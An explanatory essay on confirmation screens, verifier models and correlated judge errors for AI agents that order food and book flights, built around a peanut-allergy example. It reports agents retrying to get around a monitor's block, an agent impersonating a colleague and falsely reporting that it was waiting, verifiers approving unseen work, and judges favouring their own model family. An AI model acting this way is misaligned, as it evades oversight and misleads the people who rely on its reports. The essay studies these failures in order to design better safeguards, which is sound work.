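OpenAI gives two examples of Operator's confirmation messages. In one, the agent has drafted an email requesting a password reset and asks whether to send it. In the other, it has selected every email under a certain label and asks whether to delete them. The second message includes the label but not how many emails there are or whether any look important. A user who wants to know has to inspect the browser window.

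A user could catch the serious errors in OpenAI's 100 tasks only if the confirmation message showed the relevant detail: the recipient's address for the misdirected email, the date for the medication reminder, and the name of the item for the food delivery. Most people would say yes to a general question such as "Shall I set the reminder?", and the agent would count as having asked.

Even when the screen has the right field, the agent may fill it in wrongly. After buying Fowler's eggs, Operator reported the total as $19.68, nearly $12 too low, probably because the checkout page hid some fees. If it had asked for approval using that figure, Fowler might have agreed to the wrong price. In another test, he asked Operator to find a cheaper internet plan, and it reported one for $13 a month. The page showed "-$13", the difference from what he was paying.

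The summary a person approves is safer if it takes the price, date and dish from the seller's final checkout page, or shows that page directly. This prevents the agent from repeating its own misreading, but it doesn't help if the seller's page hides a fee or lists the wrong allergens.

An allergy is harder to display because the checkout page doesn't have it, and the agent may not have it either. When OpenAI launched the ChatGPT agent, it disabled ChatGPT's memory so that attackers couldn't use the agent to extract personal data, and said it might revisit the decision. With memory disabled, an allergy mentioned in an earlier conversation can't appear beside the dish.

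### Whether the person notices

Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use Magentic-UI for an hour. All had some familiarity with AI agents, and half had spent time in the previous month using one that controls a computer. Each ran three tasks at once: ordering a Hawaiian pizza from a restaurant, collecting tuna recipes in a file, and working out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium.

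The participants checked the agent's work in different ways. One read the code and every screenshot, while another glanced at results as they appeared. Four usually reviewed the work after the final result, which is fine for a list of recipes but too late to correct a pizza order that has already been placed. Four examined the details only if something in the output looked wrong.

Someone who checks an order only when something looks wrong could easily approve the satay noodles, because "Two satay noodles, $34" looks like a normal dinner. A person with a lifelong peanut allergy would probably still notice the risk, but a friend ordering for them might not.

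Some participants also saw a problem and let it pass. One knew the agent had returned five of the six recipes and called that "probably good enough". Another saw that it had taken aquarium prices from somewhere other than the official website, and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." So the third step requires a person to both see an error and think it matters.

People did catch errors that depended on facts about themselves or their request. One user noticed that the agent had wrongly assumed they weren't a Washington resident, which affected the aquarium price. Another saw that it had picked Monday prices after being told to choose a weekend day. Fowler questioned the $13 internet plan because he knew he was paying $68. Approval is strongest against errors like these, because the user may know things that no database contains, such as that tonight's guest doesn't eat shellfish.

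Mozannar and colleagues didn't plant errors in the orders and count how many people stopped them, so the study doesn't show how often people catch errors. Twelve people would be too few to estimate a rate anyway. The participants also knew researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful than they would be at home.

Rare errors are probably harder to notice than these. If someone orders dinner through an agent once a week and one order in 50 is wrong, they are asked to approve roughly one bad order a year. By then, pressing "yes" may have become a habit. The people in the Magentic-UI study were using the system for the first time, so they had no chance to form that habit.

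### Getting the correction into the order

A person who notices the peanuts can cancel the order, but that leaves two people without dinner, so most users will want to change it instead.

Magentic-UI's guard offers only approval or rejection, and four of the 12 participants asked for a third option. If a user rejects a noodle dish because of the sauce but doesn't give a reason, the agent may treat the price as the problem and order a cheaper dish with the same sauce.

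Giving a reason doesn't guarantee that the agent will act on it. Three participants were disappointed that the system didn't work their changes into its plan. One said that "it seemed like it had a set idea of what it wanted to do". An agent might similarly acknowledge the allergy but remove only one of the two portions of satay.

Agents can also try to get around a refusal. OpenAI's Astra card describes a test of what agents do after a second model blocks one of their actions. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to circumvent the block in 5% of runs, nearly always by retrying a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The test involved office work and refusals by software, so the rates may not apply when a person rejects a dinner order. But rejecting an order should at least prevent the agent from submitting the same basket again.

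The user needs to see and approve the corrected order too, because the replacement dish may cause a new problem. Three participants found it excessive to have to approve a changed plan after asking for the change themselves. If the user picks the new dish from a short list that shows its ingredients and final price, that choice can serve as the approval, but the user should check the order again if the agent picks the dish.

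### What approval costs

Reading a short summary takes a few seconds. If each approval takes ten seconds, approvals take about nine minutes a year for someone who orders dinner every week. If one order in 50 is wrong, that person will see about one wrong order a year. Each approval takes only a ninth of the 90 seconds needed to order by hand.

Being interrupted can burden the user more than reading the approval request. A slow agent asks its question after the user has turned to something else, and the user then has to recall what the order was for. Slowness was the main complaint about Magentic-UI, raised by eight of the 12 participants. On a separate set of web tasks, the system's median running time was about 114 seconds when it succeeded and 237 seconds when it failed. Two participants found it hard to return to a task they had left. One said it was difficult to know what the agent had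 done without checking straight away.

Booking flights takes longer. The week after United banned AI agents, the travel magazine Afar published a test in which a writer asked Google's Gemini agent for a nonstop flight from the Washington, D.C. area to Cancún, with set dates and baggage rules. The agent took 21 minutes to find a $767 fare. It stopped for the traveller's details, filled them in slowly, and stopped again to ask whether to buy. Google's AI Mode, a search tool that doesn't book, found a flight for $138 less in under ten seconds. Meta's Muse agent found the same cheaper fare in three minutes and also asked before booking.

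Most of the 21 minutes went on the search rather than on approval. But a slow agent makes approval harder to give, because the traveller is unlikely to be watching when the agent finally asks. Afar notes that fares can expire while an agent works. They can also expire while it waits for an answer. If the traveller approves a $767 fare an hour later and it has risen to $840, the approval doesn't cover the new fare. The agent should check the fare again after the approval, and ask again if it has changed.

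Unneeded questions add to the burden on the person. Six of the 12 Magentic-UI participants thought the system didn't need approval to put an item in the basket, since that was low risk. Four wanted approval before a payment, and two of them would rather have too many approvals than miss an important one. Two participants thought the number of approval requests was about right. For the dinner order, one question just before "place order" would satisfy most of the participants.

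Constant supervision takes far more of the user's time than a single approval. On some sensitive sites, such as email services, Operator used a "watch mode" that paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page. This would probably have stopped the egg purchase if it had been active on Instacart, but it also keeps the user from doing anything else. One Magentic-UI participant said that watching the agent the whole time "defeats the whole purpose". Others felt able to leave it running because they expected it to stop before anything important. Relying on this works only if the agent does stop, and Fowler had also walked away when Operator bought the eggs.

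Asking the user a question before the agent starts may be more useful than asking for approval at the end. Five participants wanted the agent to ask more when a request was vague, and one suggested that an agent looking for restaurants should ask about the budget and whether the user is vegan. "Any allergies?" takes about as long to answer as "Place this order?", and the answer keeps satay out of the basket. Two participants preferred to get several questions in one interruption, so the agent could ask about allergies, budget and delivery time together.

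Mozannar and colleagues also tested how much occasional help improves results, using a language model to play the user. The system completed 30.3% of 162 research questions alone and 51.9% with a simulated user who had extra information about the task. It asked for help in only 10% of tasks. Part of the gain came from other kinds of help, because the simulated user also commented on plans and supplied the final answer itself in 18% of tasks. Still, the result suggests that an agent can get useful information from a person without interrupting them constantly.

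Travellers don't yet seem eager to give up the final decision. Afar cites a Skift survey in which 2% of leisure travellers were willing to let an autonomous agent book a ticket, and an airline industry survey in which nearly half of passengers had used AI to plan trips and search for flights. People who use an agent every week may come to feel differently, and some may tell it to stop asking for approval. OpenAI tested Dots, its always-on agents, in scenarios where the user had told the agent never to ask permission. In early tests, OpenAI found weaknesses in how Dots sought confirmation, and it reports that changes to the confirmation policy fixed them in the scenarios it tested.

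### Two screens for the same dinner

The satay order could reach the user on either of these screens:

| | Short screen | Screen with the allergy |
|---|---|---|
| Dish | 2 × satay noodles | 2 × satay noodles |
| Price | $34 | $34 including delivery (your limit: $40) |
| Allergies on file | Not shown | Peanuts |
| Ingredients | Not shown | Satay sauce, usually made with ground peanuts. The restaurant lists no allergens for this dish. |
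| Choices | Place order / Cancel | Choose another dish / Cancel / Order anyway |

The short screen takes two or three seconds to read, and nothing on it is false, but the user has to remember the allergy and know what satay contains. The longer screen takes perhaps ten seconds and shows both facts together, so even a friend who has never eaten satay can see the conflict. It also lets the user fix the order without starting again.

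This layout is based on the errors people caught in the cases above. Fowler had $68 in mind when he read $13, and the participant who spotted the Monday prices had asked for a weekend. Both could compare the agent's result with something they already knew. The longer screen shows that comparison to people who don't have it in mind. How many more orders it would stop is unknown. Showing each version to a few hundred people, with errors planted among ordinary orders, would measure this.

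Software that can display a conflict between an order and the user's allergy can usually detect it, and should return the order to the agent before the user sees it. The approval screen is most useful when the software can't tell whether there is a conflict. For example, some cooks make satay sauce without peanuts, so the software can't tell whether the dish is safe for a user with a peanut allergy if the restaurant hasn't listed its allergens. The user can call the restaurant or choose something else, and the agent should not treat no reply as approval.

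If the agent has no allergy on record, the approval screen should show "Allergies on file: none" and let the user add one. Without that line, the user can't tell that the agent never received their allergy information. For a dinner for two, the screen could also include a field for the other person's allergies, since the profile covers only the account holder.

If every order came with a warning, users would soon click past it. A pizza for a user with no dietary needs can have a two-line summary, and the agent can save the longer screen for orders that involve an allergy or missing ingredients. The button that places the order should also name what the user is accepting, because "Order anyway, may contain peanuts" is harder to press by habit than "Yes".

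An approval request for a flight should show the destination city beside the one the traveller asked for. Afar gives the example of an agent that sends a traveller to LAN instead of LAX. The codes differ by one letter, but "Lansing, Michigan" beside "You asked for: Los Angeles" is hard to miss. The request should also include the day of the week with the date, and show "non-refundable" next to the traveller's remark that her plans may change.

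## Automated double-checking and the mistakes it shares with the agent

A verification loop can stop a mistaken order, such as the satay noodles, before the user sees it, but only if it uses information the agent lacked or ignored. A check that reads the same menu in the same way will often repeat the agent's mistake. Designers can choose among five kinds of check, which differ mainly in the information they use.

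### Five ways to check an order

The simplest check is a fixed rule that compares the dish's ingredient list with the user's allergy record and returns "conflict", "no conflict" or "unknown". If the menu lists peanuts in the satay noodles and the profile lists a peanut allergy, the rule stops the order every time. It runs almost instantly and costs almost nothing. Hospital prescribing software can compare a new drug with a patient's recorded allergies in the same way.

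A rule covers only the cases its author thought of. One that searches for the word "peanut" will pass an entry containing "satay sauce" and block one labeled "peanut-free". *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes test scripts that decided whether an agent had succeeded at computer tasks. Two researchers reviewed the results and found that the scripts had passed no failed runs but had rejected about 35 successful ones. In one of these, the agent had added a column in position D, but the script checked only column C.

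The same model can also reread its own work. It gets the request and the filled form, usually with its own notes, and either approves the order or corrects it. This may catch a slip, such as ordering one portion instead of two. But if the model didn't connect satay with peanuts the first time, it may miss the link again. *Viva La Vida* (2026), which studies AI systems that search for mathematical proofs, cites earlier research showing that models fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback.

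Agents can overlook evidence they already have. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error had appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. In the paper's main example, an agent was supposed to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some files. The agent instead renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A language model classified the 95 runs, so its mistakes could affect the percentages.

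A different model can also judge the form against the request, using the same material and returning a verdict with a reason. It may connect satay with peanuts where the agent's model didn't. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) identifies two common errors in such judges. They accept partial evidence as meeting the whole requirement, and they add requirements that nobody set. With the dinner order, a judge might accept a note saying "no peanuts please" as proof that the dish is safe, or reject a suitable dish because the user hadn't mentioned noodles.

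Reading back the confirmation page catches a different kind of error. The software compares the dish, quantity, price and address on the seller's page with the request, so it can find a missing portion, an added fee or an old address. It is most useful on the final checkout page, before payment. It misses mistakes in the agent's own choices. For example, the page shows "2 × satay noodles", as the agent intended, but doesn't mention the allergy.

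The last kind of check obtains new information. The agent asks the restaurant whether the satay sauce contains peanuts, or asks the user about allergies, and uses the answer to accept or reject the dish. This is the only check that can correct a wrong menu, but it is also the slowest. The restaurant may not reply, or the person who answers may guess.

### A procedure that stops when information is missing

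A check fails closed if it stops the order, rather than letting it proceed, when something goes wrong or the information it needs is missing. For the satay order, the procedure could be:

1. Get the allergy record from the user's profile, not from the agent's summary. If the record is blank or won't load, ask the user.
2. Read the dishes, quantities, price and address from the basket page.
3. Compare them with the request: two portions, under $40, the right address. If anything differs, return the order to the agent with the reason.
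4. Compare each dish with the allergy. Mark it "conflict" if the menu lists peanuts. Mark it "clear" if the menu lists the dish's allergens without peanuts and such dishes don't usually contain them. Otherwise mark it "unknown".
5. Return any dish marked "conflict". If a dish is "unknown", ask the restaurant once and wait five minutes. Accept the dish only if the restaurant clearly says that it contains no peanuts.
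6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for each new basket. After three failed baskets, stop and tell the user why.
7. Show a basket that passes to the user. After approval, read the checkout page again, and place the order only if it matches what the user approved.
8. If any check crashes or times out, don't place the order.

Suppose the restaurant lists no allergens for its satay noodles. The dish is marked "unknown", and when the restaurant hasn't replied after five minutes, the order goes back to the agent with the reason. The agent switches to a restaurant that publishes allergens and chooses vegetable fried rice, which lists only soy and egg. That basket passes the check, and the user sees it. The five-minute wait and three-basket limit are design choices that another service might set differently.

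The limit on retries matters for safety as well as speed. If a check misses 10% of unsafe baskets at random, an agent that proposes three unsafe baskets has a 27% chance of getting at least one through. With ten baskets, the chance is 65%.

The check should return a bad order to the agent instead of editing it. *TeamBench* (2026) tested teams of AI agents in which one planned, one did the work and one verified it. Some verifiers edited the work when they should only have judged it. When the work was already close to passing, these edits lowered the score by about 10 points.

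The new basket also needs a full check. In 31% of the failed runs in Wang and colleagues' study, an error was flagged but never removed.

Failing closed can also block safe orders. *Viva La Vida* traces verification failures in its proof-search system to failing closed on errors while requiring all verifiers to agree. With both rules in place, a single broken check can block every order. The software should therefore record "the check did not run" separately from "the dish is unsafe", so that someone repairs the check and the user doesn't mistake the fault for an allergy risk.

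### How accurate model judges are

Most measurements of automated checks come from tests in which an agent finishes a computer task and a model judges whether the agent succeeded. For these tests, the catch rate is the share of failed runs that the judge rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs it rejects.

In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of judging whether an agent had completed its task. In the first, a model looked once at the record of the run and gave a verdict. In the second, a model wrote a short program to inspect the result. The third, also called VeriCUA, explores the app, lists what the task requires, and keeps gathering evidence, for example by opening a file or taking a new screenshot. It marks each requirement as met, unmet or unknown, and doesn't mark one as met just because the agent says it has finished.

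| Check | Phone tasks: catch rate / false alarms | Desktop tasks: catch rate / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Single look at the run | 84.6% / 30.3% | 72.1% / 25.0% |
| Generated program | 83.1% / 15.2% | 74.1% / 21.9% |
| VeriCUA | 92.3% / 12.1% | 86.1% / 28.7% |

These rates follow from the false-positive and recall figures that Sun and colleagues report. A run counts as rejected when VeriCUA can't decide, which happened in 18% of the phone tasks and 22% of the desktop tasks. A fail-closed check would also reject an undecided order.

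The agents and all three checks ran on the same model, Gemini 3 Flash. VeriCUA still missed only about half as many failures as the single look, because of how it gathered evidence. A designer who has only one model can therefore still improve a check by giving it new evidence.

In the earlier example of 1,000 orders with 20 wrong, a checker with VeriCUA's error rates on phone tasks would catch about 18 of the wrong orders but also stop about 119 correct ones, so roughly 87% of its stops would be false alarms. *E-valuator* (2025) presents a statistical method for keeping a verifier's false-alarm rate below a chosen level.

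Judges of web tasks vary even more. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that two older judges, WebVoyager and WebJudge, accepted at least 45% and 22% of failed runs, respectively. The paper's Universal Verifier accepted 1% to 8%. It used a newer model, GPT-5.2, while the older judges used GPT-4o and o4-mini, so its design may not account for the whole improvement. The paper also cites an earlier test of 1,302 runs in which no judge exceeded 70% precision, so at least 30% of the runs each judge accepted had failed.

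Two features of the Universal Verifier would suit food orders. It writes its list of requirements before it reviews the agent's actions, because a model that does both at once tends to write requirements that fit those actions. It also checks separately for things the user didn't ask for, such as an extra item in the basket. A checklist made from the request alone could miss a $12 dessert, since "dinner for two" doesn't mention dessert.

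A verifier can also approve work without looking at it. In *TeamBench*, verifiers that gave a verdict on faulty work accepted it 49.4% of the time. The rate falls to 22.3% if cases without a verdict count as rejections. Some of the verifiers that accepted faulty work hadn't inspected the evidence.

Other studies report a single score that combines both kinds of error. *OS-Harm* (Kuntz, Duzan and colleagues, 2025) compared an automated judge with human reviewers on computer tasks and reported an F1 score of 0.79 for safety and 0.76 for accuracy. F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, so it doesn't show whether the judge's errors were mostly missed dangers or false alarms, which matters a great deal for someone with an allergy.

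All these tests used finished runs. A check just before the commit step of a dinner order would cover fewer steps, but the outcome wouldn't be known yet, so the check could do better or worse than these figures.

### Asking again without showing the first answer

*Auto Review* (Qamar, Raghuvanshi and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the form of the question matters. It describes software from Infinitus Systems that phones health insurers to collect details of patients' coverage. The live system got 9.8% to 12.9% of values wrong in three difficult fields: the insurance representative's name, the call's reference number and the patient's group number. After each call, a second program reviews the transcript and approves each value or sends it to a person.

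Qamar and colleagues tested two methods. In direct verification, the model receives the transcript and the value and checks whether the value is correct. In direct extraction, the model receives only the transcript and extracts the value, and the software compares that with the value being checked.

They report precision and recall for approved values. If 10.8% of the representatives' names in the test were wrong, as in their data generally, those scores imply roughly these rates:

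| Method for checking names | Wrong names caught | Correct names sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5, shown the name | 68% | 15% |
| Gemini 1.5, finding the name itself | 91% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 trained for the task, shown the name | 28% | 0.2% |

Hiding the first answer made Gemini catch many more errors, but Gemini also sent more than half of the correct names to a person. The trained GPT-3.5 model, which also had corrected transcripts, had the best F1 score of any model shown the name but caught the fewest errors in the table. About nine in ten names were already correct, so a model could score well by approving almost everything.

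Both methods relied on the same transcript, so a mistake in it could mislead both. If the speech-recognition software transcribed "Sabrina" as "Rina", the live system and the reviewer could agree on the wrong name. Qamar and colleagues trained another model to repair transcripts by comparing ten alternative versions of what the speaker said. With direct extraction, this raised the share of correct values that were approved from 37% to 42% on average, while precision stayed at about 98%.

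They suggest using direct extraction for critical fields and direct verification for the others. For a flight, the date is critical, so the second model could work out the date for "next Friday" from the traveller's request alone, then compare it with the form. For dinner, it could list the dishes on the menu that suit someone with a peanut allergy before the software shows it the agent's choice.

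Running the models cost about $303, including $260 for tests with audio recordings. The text tests cost $20 for Gemini and $23 for GPT-3.5. If the $20 covered one pass over the 2,260 test calls, each check cost just under one cent. The review happens after the call because the live system has too little time and computing power for it. An ordering agent can't postpone the check in this way, because the order would already have been placed.

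### The critic in Google Chrome

Google has built a second model into Chrome, called the User Alignment Critic, to review an agent's actions before they happen. Parker (2025) describes the process in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*. A planning model reads the web page and proposes an action, such as adding a T-shirt to the basket. If the critic judges that the action doesn't serve the user's goal, it blocks the action and sends the planner feedback for another attempt. After repeated failures, the planner can hand control back to the user. Google Cloud describes the same critic as part of Chrome's auto browse feature.

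The critic is mainly meant to stop attacks that place new instructions for the agent in a web page's text. It receives only metadata describing the proposed action, not the page's unfiltered content, so those instructions can't reach it directly.

In the satay order, this protection also keeps the critic from reading the ingredients on the menu. Adding satay noodles to the basket serves the goal of ordering dinner, so the critic could block it only if the user's goal mentioned the allergy and the metadata named the dish. Google built both the planner and the critic with Gemini models, so the two may also make the same mistakes. Parker doesn't report how often the critic catches bad actions, how often it blocks good ones, or how much delay it adds.

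Chrome's agent also tries to pause before a purchase or payment and either get the user's permission or ask the user to complete the step. Chrome uses a fixed list to decide which sensitive sites, such as banks, need the user's confirmation before the agent visits them. The critic therefore reviews many small actions that a person would find tedious to check, while the user makes the final decision on a purchase.

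### Why two checks can miss the same order

Dependent misses are errors that two checks both miss because they rely on the same information or reasoning. The more misses the checks share, the less the second one helps. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of 1,000 wrong orders. If they fail independently, the second misses 10 of the 100 that the first missed, so 1% of the wrong orders get through. If both miss the same 100 orders, the second check catches nothing new and 10% get through.

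The general formula is:

share missed by both = P(first check misses) × P(second check misses, if the first missed)

When both checks miss the same share *p*, and their misses have correlation *ρ*, the share missed by both is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). A correlation of 0 means that the misses are unrelated, and 1 means that they are identical. It can also be negative if each check tends to catch what the other misses. For two checks that each miss 10%:

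| Correlation between misses | Missed by both, out of 1,000 wrong orders |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.34 | 41 |
| 0.39 | 45 |
| 0.53 | 58 |
| 1 | 100 |

The middle three correlations come from studies of model judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine models that judged how pairs of sentences relate. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product labels for online shops, found 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Neither study tested food orders, and both counted wrong rejections as well as wrong acceptances, so the table only illustrates how large the effect could be.

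If two checks each miss 10% of wrong orders, a company that assumed their errors were independent would expect 1% of wrong orders, or 10 in every 1,000, to get past both. At a correlation of 0.39, 4.5% would, or 45 in every 1,000. The second check would still more than halve the number of errors that get through.

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a design for having several AI models approve an action. If the models come from one family and nobody has measured how their failures are correlated, the design cautiously assumes a high correlation, up to 1. A delivery service could measure the correlation by putting the same few hundred deliberately wrong orders through both checks and counting those that both miss.

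### How often models make the same mistake

Choosing models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and more answer choices, the figures were 42% and 13%.

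Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to over 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

A model judges an agent too leniently when the two share errors. If both misclassify satay as peanut-free, the judge will mark the agent's mistake as correct. On the leaderboards, Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company.

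Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. They measured how similarly models answered questions, beyond the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. All nine models they tested as judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test. They also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

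Both studies used models that are now old. Later work suggests that the problem remains, though its size varies. Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families but provided only about as much information as two independent judges. All nine gave the wrong answer on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent judges would have done so on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

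*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model reached 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured favouritism more directly by having four families of open models judge pairs of answers. Each family favoured its own answers by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, after accounting for quality. Swapping the order of the two answers changed the verdict in 55.4% of cases. A check that compares two dinners could therefore pick one simply because of where it appears in the prompt.

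Other results are more favourable to using several models. In *SynthAVE*, a panel of 21 judges, each combining a model with a set of instructions, was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but it still beat every individual judge. Adding a model from a new family helped more than giving an existing model new instructions.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* found that the errors of three strong models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. This suggests that such models can catch some of each other's mistakes, but it doesn't establish that they fail independently, because the overlap expected by chance depends on how often each model is wrong. If two independent judges were each wrong on 20% of items, both would be wrong on about 11% of the items that at least one got wrong.

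Together, the studies support using a model from a different family for the second check, but they don't support multiplying the two miss rates as if they were independent. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that adding judges can make a panel more likely to accept a wrong answer if the judges share a blind spot. If most judges believe that satay is safe, for example, a larger panel is more likely to approve it. The paper also recommends measuring a verifier's errors again whenever the agent's model changes, because wrong answers from stronger models pass fixed checks more often.

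### What a second nurse catches

Hospitals have long used a similar safeguard, in which two nurses check the patient and the medicine before giving certain high-risk drugs. Although the second nurse is a person with separate training, a systematic review cited in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the studies in that review hadn't established whether the nurses checked independently.

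*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* reports an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. That is about 29% fewer errors, far less than the 90% reduction expected from an independent second check that misses only one error in ten. A second check can also spread responsibility, so that each nurse relies on the other.

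Part of the explanation is that nurses don't always check independently. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* distinguishes independent verification from "primed" confirmation. If one nurse says "this is 5 milligrams, right?", the other already has the answer in mind. Asking the second nurse to read the label before hearing the dose is the human equivalent of Qamar and colleagues' direct extraction. The review also lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the belief that a check is unnecessary among the reasons nurses skip double-checking.

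In simulations, people who check for errors still miss them. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that a double-check could still have stopped, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these, the nurses discussed the incorrect step but didn't recognise it as wrong. *Opioid Room of Horrors* describes a hospital exercise with deliberate errors. Only 55% of participants spotted the documented allergy, and the typical participant carried out one of the seven items on the double-check list.

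A model that receives the agent's conclusion along with the question is in much the same position as the nurse who has just heard the dose. The paediatric simulation also shows that completing a checklist item isn't enough if the checker doesn't know the right answer. Ordering dinner is very different from giving emergency drugs, though, and software doesn't get tired or skip items because the ward is busy.

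### Which checks add information

A check adds information when it uses a source the agent didn't use, such as the user's allergy record or an answer from the restaurant. A different model given the same material may add knowledge, for example that satay usually contains peanuts, but it can't identify an allergy the material leaves out. When the same model rereads the material, it mostly repeats the agent's interpretation.

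*RAILS* (2026), a proposed system for settling payments between AI agents, turns this distinction into a rule. In its worked example, a model judge approves work partly because the agent's own report describes it as sound. The system gives that verdict no weight because it relies on the agent's account. For the dinner order, a statement like "I checked, and this dish is safe" should likewise carry no weight until another source supports it.

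The table shows what each check could do about the different ways an allergy can go missing.

| Check | The agent never got the allergy | The agent ignored the allergy | The menu's allergen data are missing | The menu's allergen data are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Catches it if the rule reads a separate record | Catches it if the menu lists peanuts | Stops the order if a blank means "unknown" | Misses it |
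| Same model rereads | Misses it | May catch it | May catch it from general knowledge | Will probably miss it |
| Different model judges | Misses it unless it gets the user's profile | Will often catch it | May catch it from general knowledge | May catch it if satay labelled peanut-free seems suspicious |
| Confirmation page | Misses it | Misses it unless the software also compares the dish with the allergy | Misses it | Misses it |
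| New information | Catches it by asking the user | Catches it if the question mentions peanuts | Catches it if the restaurant knows | Catches it if the restaurant knows |

For a user with a peanut allergy, the most useful combination of checks is a fixed rule that reads the allergy from the profile and a question to the restaurant when the menu leaves any doubt. A model judge also helps because it can recognise dishes that the rule's author didn't list. It is still worth checking the quantity, price and address on the confirmation page, since neither the rule nor the restaurant's answer covers them.

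## Working out which check is worth its cost

An automated check may cost a cent or two, and an approval takes a few seconds of someone's attention. Whether either is worth having depends on how often the agent gets an order wrong and how much harm a wrong order does. Together, these figures give the expected cost per order, which is the average over many similar orders. The best arrangement is the one with the lowest expected cost, unless some harm is too serious to trade against money.

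### The expected cost of an order

The expected cost has three parts:

expected cost = (chance of an error × share of errors missed × loss from an error) + cost of checking + (chance of a false alarm × cost of a false alarm)

The loss includes all the harm, whoever ends up paying for it. For a user with a peanut allergy who orders dinner through an agent, suppose that:

- the agent prepares an unsafe order 0.2% of the time, or once in 500 orders;
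- an unsafe order that goes through costs $5,000 on average;
- a person notices 70% of unsafe orders, and each approval costs $0.25 of their time;
- a verifier catches 90% of unsafe orders, costs $0.02 to run, and questions 3% of correct orders at a cost of $0.25 each.

These are all assumptions. The $0.25 equals ten seconds at $90 an hour or 36 seconds at $25 an hour, so it leaves some room for the cost of being interrupted. The 3% is optimistic, since the VeriCUA judge rejected 12% of successful phone tasks. At 12%, though, false alarms would add only about two cents to each order.

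With no check, the expected cost is 0.2% × $5,000 = $10.00. Approval alone misses 30% of the unsafe orders, which leaves $3.00 of that loss, and the person's time adds $0.25, for a total of $3.25. The verifier alone leaves $1.00, and running it and handling false alarms adds about $0.03, for a total of $1.03. If a person also approves every order and notices 70% of what the verifier missed, the remaining loss falls to $0.30 and the total to $0.58.

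The same checks give different results for a pizza with the wrong topping and a non-refundable flight on the wrong day:

| Order | Chance of error, loss | No check | Approval only | Verifier only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner with a peanut allergy | 0.2%, $5,000 | $10.00 | $3.25 | $1.03 | $0.58 |
| Pizza with the wrong topping | 5%, $15 | $0.75 | $0.48 | $0.10 | $0.30 |
| Non-refundable flight | 1%, $400 | $4.00 | $1.45 | $0.43 | $0.40 |

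The verifier alone is cheapest for the pizza order, where asking the user to approve every order would triple the cost. Using both checks is clearly cheapest for the allergy case. For the flight, using both checks costs three cents less than using the verifier alone, but the inputs are invented, so that difference is too small to show which option is cheaper.

The verifier lowers the cost in every row because it is cheap to run. For the dinner order, it pays for itself if an unsafe order costs more than about $15. It would save less if a false alarm made the user abandon the order instead of answering a quick question. If each false alarm cost $5 and the verifier flagged 12% of correct pizza orders, its total cost would rise from $0.10 to about $0.70, just below the $0.75 for no check.

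### When approval is worth adding

Approval can save money only on errors that the verifier misses. It is worth adding if:

chance of an error × share the verifier misses × share of those the person catches × loss > cost of approval

Adding approval after the verifier is worthwhile only if the loss it is expected to prevent exceeds its cost. For the allergy, approval prevents 0.2% × 10% × 70% × $5,000 = $0.70 per order and costs $0.25. For the flight, it prevents $0.28. For the pizza, it prevents about $0.05, and even a person who caught every error would prevent less than $0.08.

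The 70% in this calculation applies only to orders that the verifier has already missed, and a person may find those harder than the rest. For example, if both rely on the same incomplete menu, both can miss that a dish contains peanuts. If the person catches only 20% of what the verifier missed, using both checks costs $1.08 per dinner, against $1.03 for the verifier alone, so adding approval is no longer worth its cost. To break even, the person would have to catch 25% of what the verifier missed in the allergy case and about 63% in the flight case.

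A better approval screen can change this result. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research in which people checked an AI system's output more actively when checking took less effort or the consequences of a mistake were more obvious. It also warns that researchers have rarely tested whether such findings apply to agents that act on their own. If showing the allergy beside the ingredients raised the share of mistakes the person catches from 20% to 70%, it would save $0.50 per dinner, twice the cost of the approval.

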